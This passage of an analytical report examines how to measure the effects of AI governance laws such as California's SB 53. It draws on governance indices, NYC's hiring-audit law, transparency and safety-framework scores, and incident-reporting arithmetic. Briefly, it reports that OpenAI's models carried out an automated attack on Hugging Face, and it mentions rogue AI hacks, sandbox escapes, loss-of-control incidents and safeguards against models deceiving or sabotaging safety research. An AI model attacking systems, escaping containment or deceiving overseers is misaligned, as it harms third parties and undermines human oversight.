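A legislature that looked for a law's effect in scores like these after one year would almost certainly find none, whether or not the law worked. This must be partly because institutions usually change slowly. The method also makes change harder to see, because when a source publishes only every few years, the producers reuse its last value in the years between. A less demanding standard helps a little, since about a third of the 27-year changes are significant with 68% ranges.

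Before the 2025 revision, the model set the world average to zero every year, so an equal improvement everywhere would have disappeared from the scores. AI indices scaled from the lowest country to the highest have the same problem. The revised model lets the average move. The team also added a scale from 0 to 100 whose fixed ends represent imaginary countries with the worst and best possible results on every globally representative source. Under the revised model, regulatory quality has improved worldwide since 1996, and the change is statistically significant. The team recalculated every earlier year using the new method, so users can compare 2024 with 2004 without mistaking a change of method for a change in a country.

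Errors in the scores also affect research that uses those scores. If two equally accurate ratings have a correlation of 0.67, about a third of the variation in each is noise. Assuming the errors are random, a researcher who used one of them to predict economic growth would, on average, estimate the relationship at about two-thirds of its true size. When the rating is the outcome, as in a study of whether a law improved governance, random noise makes a real effect harder to distinguish from chance but doesn't shrink the estimated effect on average.

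### Forty-one countries that outlaw bribery

The 2008 article is best known for comparing rules-based and outcome-based indicators. Kaufmann and Kraay grant that rules-based indicators are appealingly clear. One can easily check whether a country has an anti-corruption commission, and see progress when it creates one. Aid donors who want to tie money to results like this clarity.

Indicators of what the law says are less clear-cut than they seem, because someone has to judge what the law amounts to. In 2007 Kenya had a constitutional right of access to information, but an official secrets act could undermine it, and a freedom of information act was still awaiting approval. Two competent lawyers could have disagreed about whether to code Kenya as having a legal right to information.

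The bigger problem is the gap between law and practice. The Global Integrity Index, which records accountability rules and how they work, covered 41 countries in 2006. All 41 made it illegal to accept a bribe, and all but Brazil, Lebanon and Liberia had an anti-corruption commission or similar body. Yet the United States ranked 23rd of 207 on the WGI's control of corruption, while the Democratic Republic of Congo, also among the 41, ranked 200th.

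All 41 countries in the example had a law against bribery, so it can't show whether such laws reduce corruption. There was no country without one to compare them with, and corruption might have been worse everywhere without the law. But the countries had very different levels of corruption, so an indicator that records only whether the law exists can't distinguish them. A similar difficulty will arise if every frontier developer is required to publish a safety framework.

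The data on elections are similar. Every country that Global Integrity surveyed promised the right to vote, and all but three had an independent agency to monitor elections. Kaufmann and Kraay compared these legal provisions with a household survey that asked whether elections were free and fair. The correlation was slightly negative, but nearly every country had a close to perfect legal score, so there was little variation to compare. Global Integrity's experts had also rated how well the institutions worked in practice, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the survey. An evaluator who can add only one thing to a list of rules should probably add an assessment of how each rule works in practice.

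Business regulation is a better test because the rules vary more. In rich countries, the legal steps for starting a business corresponded quite closely to firms' reports of how easy it was to start one. In developing countries the correlation was very weak, and measures of corruption accounted for much of the discrepancy. How well a written rule reflects practice can therefore differ between countries.

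Outcome-based indicators avoid this gap, but they make it hard to tell which policy caused a change. If fewer people think corruption is widespread, the cause could be a new commission, better-paid officials, a freer press or the end of a scandal. Some outcomes are also too remote from governance to be very useful. The Ibrahim Index of African Governance included income per person and infant mortality, so a researcher who used it to show that good governance makes countries richer would have included income in both the measure of governance and the outcome.

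Survey wording also matters. On a five-point scale for the quality of public services, each respondent has to decide what a three means. Kaufmann and Kraay recommend asking respondents whether an official has solicited a bribe from them in the past month, rather than whether corruption is widespread. Respondents can answer the narrower question from experience, and the answer has a clear unit.

### Changing the rule to change the score

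Donors often ask for "actionable" indicators, meaning ones a government can change directly. Kaufmann and Kraay object that an actionable indicator need not be "action worthy", because changing it may not significantly affect outcomes people care about. For example, a government can pass a bribery law, but an indicator recording that wouldn't show whether the law reduces corruption more than better enforcement of existing laws would, or how soon.

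The distinction matters in practice because governments have limited political capital. If a donor rewards particular rules, a government may change those and neglect others that matter more. It may also change a rule in isolation, purely to show progress on the indicator, which the article calls "reform illusion". An AI index that gave points for an incident-reporting law would create the same incentive, because a legislature can pass the law without funding anyone to read the reports.

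The World Bank's Doing Business project was exposed to this risk. It ranked economies on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, using measures such as the number of legal steps needed to register one. Much of the information came from lawyers who described the rules. Governments could see which steps lowered their scores, and cutting those steps was an easy, visible way to rise in the ranking. Some of the cuts surely helped entrepreneurs, but law and practice match poorly in developing countries, so a higher score was poor evidence that starting a business there had become easier.

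The World Bank discontinued Doing Business in September 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Unlike reform illusion, this failure made the scores unreliable even as a record of the rules. Both problems are more likely when governments value a high rank, particularly if they have influence over the organisation producing it. The 2008 article had already raised a related concern about the World Bank's internal country ratings, because executive boards representing the rated governments had decided which ratings to publish.

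A government can't easily manipulate perception data, because the answers come from dozens of independent experts and survey firms. But a publicity campaign could improve perceptions without improving anything else.

### Can separate indicators identify the rules that matter?

An obvious response to these problems is to break an index into its components and see which specific rules go with better outcomes. If this worked, a legislature could copy the rules with the best record. Kraay and the economist Norikazu Tawara tested this approach in a 2010 working paper, *Can disaggregated indicators identify governance reform priorities?*, and in a journal version, *Can specific policy indicators identify reform priorities?* (2013). They looked for the detailed indicators in the Global Integrity Index and Doing Business that best accounted for outcomes such as investors' perceptions of corruption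 or the quality of regulation.

There are too many indicators for the number of countries covered. Global Integrity had more than 200 indicators, and its 2006 edition covered 41 countries. An ordinary regression estimates how an outcome varies with each indicator while holding the others constant, but it can't do this for 200 indicators with only 41 countries. A researcher therefore has to choose a smaller set. Even 20 indicators can be combined in over a million ways, and different combinations can produce different answers.

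Bayesian model averaging avoids relying on one choice of indicators. It considers many models of the outcome, each using a different combination of indicators, and gives more weight to models that fit the data well without needing many indicators. To judge a single indicator, the researcher adds up the weights of all the models that include it. If models that include a disclosure law for politicians have 90% of the total weight, the law is probably a useful predictor of the outcome, even though no one knows which model is correct. If they have only 5%, the law probably adds little once the other indicators are taken into account.

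Kraay and Tawara found that indicators that were important for one outcome were on average unimportant for another, even when the two outcomes were very similar. In the 2010 version, they also varied the level of detail, for example by using broader groups of rules instead of individual ones. Indicators that were important at one level were on average unimportant at another.

If a disclosure law reduced corruption, it should predict several measures of corruption reasonably well. Because the results are unstable, it is risky to set reform priorities based on any single one. The rules may still have an effect. Countries that adopt one such rule often adopt others, and with few countries the data may be insufficient to separate the rules' effects, even if each one helps. The results are also correlations, so even a rule that predicted every outcome might have been adopted mainly by countries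 that were already improving.

Unbundling an index therefore shows what each number measures, but not which component made a difference. This method would be even harder to apply to AI rules at present, because so few places have them and the three American state laws are so alike. For questions about particular interventions, Kaufmann and Kraay point to studies within a single country, such as Benjamin Olken's field experiment on corruption in Indonesian road building.

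### The dispute over perceptions

Critics have questioned whose perceptions the WGI record and whether those perceptions are accurate. Mireille Razafindrakoto and François Roubaud surveyed households in eight African countries about corruption and asked experts to predict the average answer in each country. The predictions were essentially uncorrelated with the households' answers, and the researchers concluded that the experts were wrong about everyday corruption.

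Kaufmann and Kraay reply that the households could have been wrong as well. The survey asked whether people had been "victims of corruption", and a patient in a long queue might wrongly suspect that those in front had paid bribes. Someone who paid a bribe and got what they wanted might not feel like a victim. This criticism of the question is fair, but it only partly excuses the experts, because their task was to predict what households would say. Kaufmann and Kraay also note that experts and households agree much better in many larger samples.

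Other critics allege that the sources favour the views of business, are biased against left-wing governments or show a halo effect, in which a country with a growing economy seems better governed than it is. Kaufmann and Kraay answer that surveys of business executives and of the general public produce similar corruption rankings, with a correlation of 0.7. They also found no systematic relationship between a government's political orientation and how think tanks and firms assess it. These findings are reasonable evidence against a strong business or ideological bias, but weaker evidence against a halo effect, because a booming economy could impress both executives and the public.

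In the mid-2000s, critics including Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman raised the related objection that experts may copy each other. If one agency reproduced another's ratings, the two sources would agree closely, so the model would treat both as accurate and give them more weight, when it should count them as one. The margins of error would also be too small.

Nobody can observe the errors, so Kaufmann and Kraay tested this indirectly. They reasoned that risk-rating agencies might copy each other but were unlikely to share mistakes with the managers who answer surveys of firms. Copying should therefore make the agencies agree more with each other than with the managers. For corruption in 2002–05, the average correlation among five agencies was 0.80, and their correlation with a large survey of firms was 0.81. Kaufmann and Kraay repeated the test with data since 2005 and found the same pattern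 for five of the six indicators. They call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right because the test can't detect a mistake that agencies and managers share, for instance because they read the same news.

The argument about what the six indicators should cover is harder to settle with data. Kaufmann and Kraay respond to critics that there is no agreed definition of governance, and therefore no right or wrong way to divide it up. They publish nearly all the underlying data so that others can build their own versions. This helps researchers, but most people who use a score will never rebuild it, so they depend on the producers' choices.

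In the 2025 revision, Jiang and colleagues removed 27 political indicators, some because research had not linked them firmly enough to economic or development outcomes. For example, they considered the evidence on the right to peaceful assembly too modest, though they acknowledged that the right is fundamental to democracy. The scores changed little, with a correlation of 0.99 between the versions. Choosing components for their links to development still risks circularity when the index is used to test whether governance promotes development.

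The producers of the WGI and their critics largely agree that using the indicators to judge a single reform is a misuse. The World Bank says the scores are "often too coarse" to guide the design of specific reforms, and that evaluating such reforms requires much more detailed information about the country. The indicators can support broad comparisons between countries if users take the margins of error into account. For example, the American government uses them to help decide which countries qualify for some of its aid, credit-rating agencies use them to assess the risk of lending to governments, and Disney uses them in its policy on where its products may be made.

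### Which limits are general?

Some of these difficulties come from relying on people's perceptions. Respondents in an authoritarian state may be afraid to answer honestly, people in different countries may mean different things by corruption, and a news scandal can change opinions faster than it changes conduct. An index built from laws, patents or company records avoids most of these problems.

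Objective indicators also have measurement error. Kaufmann and Kraay argue that they would disagree about a country's governance because each captures only part of a broad concept. For example, the number of AI laws and the number of safety institutes would rank countries differently even if both counts were perfect. Most AI indices publish a score without a margin of error, so users can't tell whether a difference of half a point is meaningful.

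Governance indicators also have two general limits. Laws can differ from practice, and it is hard to link a broad outcome to one policy. Measuring rules instead of perceptions solves neither problem and makes it easier for governments to raise their scores on purpose.

Another weakness of using perception surveys to measure AI safety is that most respondents would have no first-hand knowledge of it. A household can report whether an official asked one of its members for a bribe, but only a frontier developer's staff and any outsiders it has allowed to examine its work know first-hand whether it ran a dangerous-capability test before releasing a model. A public survey on the subject would therefore mostly measure the company's reputation.

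## What have studies of individual companies' compliance shown?

Researchers can study how individual companies respond to a rule instead of relying on national scores. Most such studies have had to use what the companies chose to publish, so they measure publication well and the content of published documents fairly well, but reveal little about the companies' behaviour. Frontier AI laws are too new to have produced much of this research, so this section begins with a New York City law on hiring software, which the city had enforced for two and a half years by the time SB 53 took effect.

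### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

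The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40% of male and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a badly biased tool can comply by publishing the result.

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find these documents (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell students to look for them at 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' records and emailed the employers in case the search had missed any documents. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.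 Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Fourteen of the 267 employers (5%) had posted an audit, but the compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. If 140 did, the rate was 10%, and if only 14 did, it was 100%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and the answer depends on things outsiders can't see, such as whether managers give the software's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could use the same product and only one of them would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

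They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have concluded that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. It may also have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these are breaches and others are legal.

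Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. If this account is accurate, the law changed the employer's behaviour in a way that would not show up in a count of published audits.

The published audits probably aren't typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because the city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a poor ratio could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case. The data are what one would expect if employers had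 withheld bad results, but they can't prove it. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential instances.

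Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The department largely didn't use its formal workbook for investigations or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Much of the gap between the department's count of one and the state auditors' 17 may therefore come from how carefully each side looked. The 17 are unconfirmed, because the state auditors called them potential violations and the department declined to commit to investigating them all fully.

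Both reviews also left out employers that had posted no audit. The department had taken its 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed only employers with published audits.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The fact that there were very few complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

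A regulator's count of violations is therefore a risky measure of compliance. If the department now follows the Comptroller's advice and reads audits more closely, it will probably find more violations, even if employers' compliance has improved. The same could happen in California if the Attorney General assigned more staff to SB 53.

Null compliance is less of a problem for the largest frontier developers, such as Google, because the state laws clearly cover them. It could become a problem for smaller companies, because the laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, and training compute is among the things that AI companies disclose least. An outsider who finds no transparency report from a lesser-known developer may be unable to tell whether it has broken the law or is below the threshold.

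### A transparency score that fell from 58 to 41

The evidence on training compute comes from a yearly index that scores AI companies instead of countries. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored 10 developers on 100 questions, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. The questions cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. They measure disclosure, so a company earns a point for publishing how much energy it used to train its model, whether the figure is high or low.

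Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition and compare it with the first two:

| Edition | Indicators | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | Same 100 | 14 | Reports from the companies, with some new disclosures | 58 | 85 |
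| 2025 | Revised set of 100 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" concludes that transparency has declined since 2024. Some of the fall is surely real, but the average scores can't show how much, because the criteria, the companies and the sources of information all changed in the same edition. The 2025 edition has more questions about how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release, and it merges or replaces many older questions, so a company that disclosed exactly the same information in both years could have lost points.

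The choice of companies also affects the average. xAI, which the index first scored in 2025, and Midjourney each received 14, the lowest score. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5, so they account for nearly five points of its 17-point fall.

Comparing the same companies across editions removes this problem but not the others. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. Refusing to submit a report is a kind of opacity, but it differs from withdrawing information that was already public. The most convincing evidence of a decline comes from specific disclosures that companies stopped making. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change in scoring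 could not explain.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is more reliable in one respect, because the questions stayed the same. However, companies published new information in the reports they submitted, for 16.6 indicators on average. The public learned more, but the index itself had prompted many of the disclosures. If a government had passed a transparency law at the start of 2024, a before-and-after comparison would probably have credited the law with those disclosures.

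Only some of the 100 indicators have much to do with SB 53. These include whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, its measures against theft of model weights, and which outsiders tested the model before release. An evaluator could track these from year to year and ignore the ones on water use or payments for licensed data.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. For example, the commitment on weight security became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, the detection of insider threats and limits on staff access.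 The average score was about 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

These commitments are mostly about behaviour, but a company could earn a point only if it had itself published evidence of that behaviour by the end of 2024. A zero could therefore mean that the company had broken its promise or that it had kept it without publishing evidence. This is another case of null compliance, and it particularly affects weight security, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment.

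The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two points out of three, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

Some companies also received points without taking any action, because under the rubric a company that makes no audio or image models could receive full marks for labelling the output of such models. Labelling accounts for four of the 30 indicators, or 13.3 percentage points, which equals Apple's entire score. Apple, which does make such models, scored zero on labelling.

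Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, and the whole team discussed the rest. But two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on a yes-or-no question where about half the answers are yes, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators for the average company, so OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic is too small to mean much, while its lead over Apple is 21.

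Much of the disagreement between scorers came from vaguely worded promises. Companies had committed, for instance, to "protecting children" without saying how. Meta earned the point by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Reasonable scorers could easily disagree about whether Meta deserved the point, and more training would not help much with such a vague promise.

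Even perfect agreement would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the researchers scored the companies only once, after they had signed, and did not compare them with companies that had not. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies advertise capabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did to meet each one, partly to clarify whether they acted differently because of it.

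### How much do safety frameworks promise?

A third group of researchers scored the kind of document that SB 53 requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each score runs from 0% for a framework that doesn't mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary one.

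Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers chose a demanding standard, so these percentages don't mean that every company failed. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more informative comparison. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying commitments that a competitor has already made.

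The scores measure how complete and specific a document is. A company can score well by promising to hire outside auditors, even if it then hires incompetent ones, or by setting clear thresholds that are far too high. It can also ignore its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public description of the model and its test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

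It is hard to tell how much the scores depend on who did the scoring. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This should make the scores consistent across companies, but it doesn't produce two independent sets of scores, so there is no agreement rate like the 75.6% in the White House study. Such a rate would be useful because the line between a "partially" and a "moderately" addressed criterion is blurry, and the two ratings differ by 25 percentage points. The researchers do publish their reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

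Rankings also depend on which documents count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch considers a much wider range of safety practices, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework contains more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both approaches are reasonable, but only the narrower one tests the document that the law requires.

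### Before and after the new duties

None of these three studies codes the same companies with the same criteria before and after SB 53 took effect, so they are more useful as baselines than as measures of the law's effect. The evidence on the White House commitments ends a year before the law took effect. Wan and colleagues had finished scoring by October 2025, no more than two months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

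Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice did score slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because signatories disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The Code may not have caused this difference, since companies that already disclosed more had less to lose by signing, and two months is very little time to change a company's reporting.

The framework scores are the best starting point for a study of SB 53, because Stelling and colleagues gave firm commitments higher marks than discretionary ones. If the threat of a fine led lawyers to replace "we will" with "we may consider", a second round of scoring should detect the change. Choosing which documents to compare would be difficult, though. For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025. The company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December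 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, and a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A researcher who compared only the two versions of the policy would miss any commitments found only in the compliance framework. A researcher who compared the May 2025 policy with the compliance framework might mistake a difference in purpose for a change in standards.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for xAI. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. A study of how the framework had changed by 2026 would find this weakening only if it started from the draft. xAI dropped the thresholds about a month before California's governor signed SB 53, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the coming law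 influenced the decision.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Under SB 53, outsiders can also judge a company's conduct against its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to keep the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

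OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model.

The reported dispute is mostly about what the framework means, so it is hard to record as compliance or non-compliance without taking a side. A company that can wait until an unclear promise applies before explaining it has a lot of room to remain compliant. Still, clarifying such promises in advance would be difficult, because the framework has to cover models nobody has built yet. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

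Counting such accusations would also be a poor way to rank companies. OpenAI's framework had the second-highest score of the 12, and the Midas Project could make its case because the framework tied a particular safeguard to a particular risk level. It would be much harder to make such a case against a company whose framework promised only "appropriate" measures.

A serious event may not appear in a compliance record. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that a company might not have to report an attack that damaged only computer systems, unless the losses were catastrophic.

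The following month, OpenAI called for the Californian law to go further, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). One expert suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Whatever the motive, a company's support for a law is poor evidence that the law has changed how it builds or tests its models.

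## What would company reports need to contain?

Researchers have studied AI companies mainly through what the companies chose to publish. The frontier AI laws require companies to write reports, some for the public and some for officials only. These reports could help show whether a rule changed anything, but they leave out much of what a researcher would need. The most serious gaps are how many incidents companies never report and how much AI use the reported incidents came from.

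### Who can read what

SB 53 creates three kinds of report. Outsiders can read the transparency report that comes with each new frontier model, but smaller frontier developers don't have to disclose in it whether anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires them to give only their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be.

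Companies may also redact these documents, and CalMatters (2025) describes trade-secret claims as a common way to avoid sharing information about their models. But SB 53 requires companies to explain what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. An investigator with the power to demand documents could therefore compare a redacted 2026 report with the full version in 2030.

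Developers submit the other two kinds of report confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

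Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report describes the model, its risks and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. These companies also report serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on the harm. The Code's list of contents for an incident report is much more detailed than California's. It includes start and end dates, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, an analysis of the causes and any related pattern of near misses.

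The OECD runs a voluntary reporting system for the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD posts the answers online, where anyone can compare them. The answers mostly describe policies in prose, so they are more useful for finding out what a company says it does than for counting incidents.

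| Report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Everyone | The report, minus redactions |
| SB 53 summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| SB 53 incident report | Cal OES | Possibly anonymised totals, from 2027 |
| EU Code model report | AI Office | At most a summary |
| EU Code serious-incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing as a matter of routine |
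| OECD format for the Hiroshima Process | Everyone | The company's answers |

### California's first incident figures

California had published no incident figures by August 2026. The first report is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. In August 2026, the entry listed no reports as filed. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where companies and members of the public submit reports, had no figures either.

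Under SB 53, the anonymised yearly report goes to the legislature and the governor. The law doesn't explicitly require the office to post it online, though the state's register has a column for a link. It also doesn't specify categories or breakdowns, so a single total might be enough to comply.

The total will cover the incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report. The office must review submissions from companies but only "may" review those from the public, so the total could rise just because the office hired more staff. Anonymity also prevents researchers from following one company over time. The office could fix this by giving each company a permanent code, although readers could probably guess some of the names because there are so few companies.

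The first report may contain very little. The state said that the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the other 79 were no more harmful, the official count for 2026 could be zero.

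Herbosch (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable in Europe, but warns that future incidents may not be. Differences between Californian and European totals would partly reflect different definitions of an incident.

California's definition may soon change. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations include broader incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI has also proposed that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise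 its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Officials would learn more from a broader definition of an incident, but the new counts would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. Suppose companies report two incidents in 2027 under the present definition and 50 in 2028 under a broader one. If only one of the 50 meets the present definition, the comparable change is from two to one. The office can preserve that comparison if each report records which of the two definitions the event meets.

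### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

Even with a stable definition, the number of reports depends on two quantities:

number of reports = number of incidents × share of incidents reported

Suppose 100 incidents occur in the year before a law, and companies report 20 of them. The law then cuts incidents to 80 and raises the share reported to 60%, so companies report 48. If the incidents are equally severe, harm has fallen by 20% while reports have risen by 140%. Anyone who saw only the reports would probably conclude that AI had become much more dangerous.

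Now suppose that use doubled over the same period, from 1 million to 2 million agent runs (an agent run is one task that an AI system carries out largely by itself).

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Reports | 20 | 48 | +140% |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million | +100% |
| Incidents per million runs | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Reports per million runs | 20 | 24 | +20% |

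Dividing incidents by use corrects for the doubling in use but not for the change in reporting, so the reported rate rose by 20% even though the true rate fell by 60%. Both the total and the rate matter, because people harmed by AI care that there were 80 incidents, while an engineer who wants to know whether each run became safer needs the rate.

A researcher who has only the two report counts can still work out how much the share of incidents reported must have grown for incidents to have fallen. Reports grew by a factor of 2.4, so the share must have grown by more than that, here from 20% to above 48%. Whether that is plausible depends on what else is known about the companies' reporting.

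The error can also make the law look more effective than it is. If heavy penalties deterred companies from reporting, the share of incidents reported might fall from 60% to 20% while the number of incidents rose from 100 to 120. Reports would fall from 60 to 24, and the law would appear very successful.

### Estimating what companies didn't report

A second, independent list of incidents makes it possible to estimate the share that companies report. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

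For AI incidents, the second list could come from victims, outside researchers and whistleblowers. Suppose these sources find 30 incidents in the year before the law, and companies had reported six of them. That suggests companies reported 20% of incidents, so the 20 reports imply a total of about 100. If outsiders find 30 incidents in the following year and companies had reported 18 of them, the share is 60%, and the 48 reports imply a total of about 80.

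The estimate assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find the incidents that companies report than the ones they don't. In practice, a spectacular incident is more likely to end up on both lists. If 12 of the first year's 30 had matched instead of six, the estimate would have been 50 incidents, half the true number. A company may also report an incident only because a victim has already made it public. Each report therefore needs a filing date and an account of how the company learned of the incident, so that researchers can identify reports that an outsider prompted.

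SB 53 already provides the start of a second list. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as companies, and from 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymised yearly report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. To match the lists, someone inside the state government would have to compare individual cases, because totals don't show which incidents appear on both.

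Victims of data breaches have their own reporting duties. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that European and British data-protection law treats a breach by an AI agent like any other. Data-protection authorities may therefore hold records of incidents that never reach an AI regulator.

### Incidents per what?

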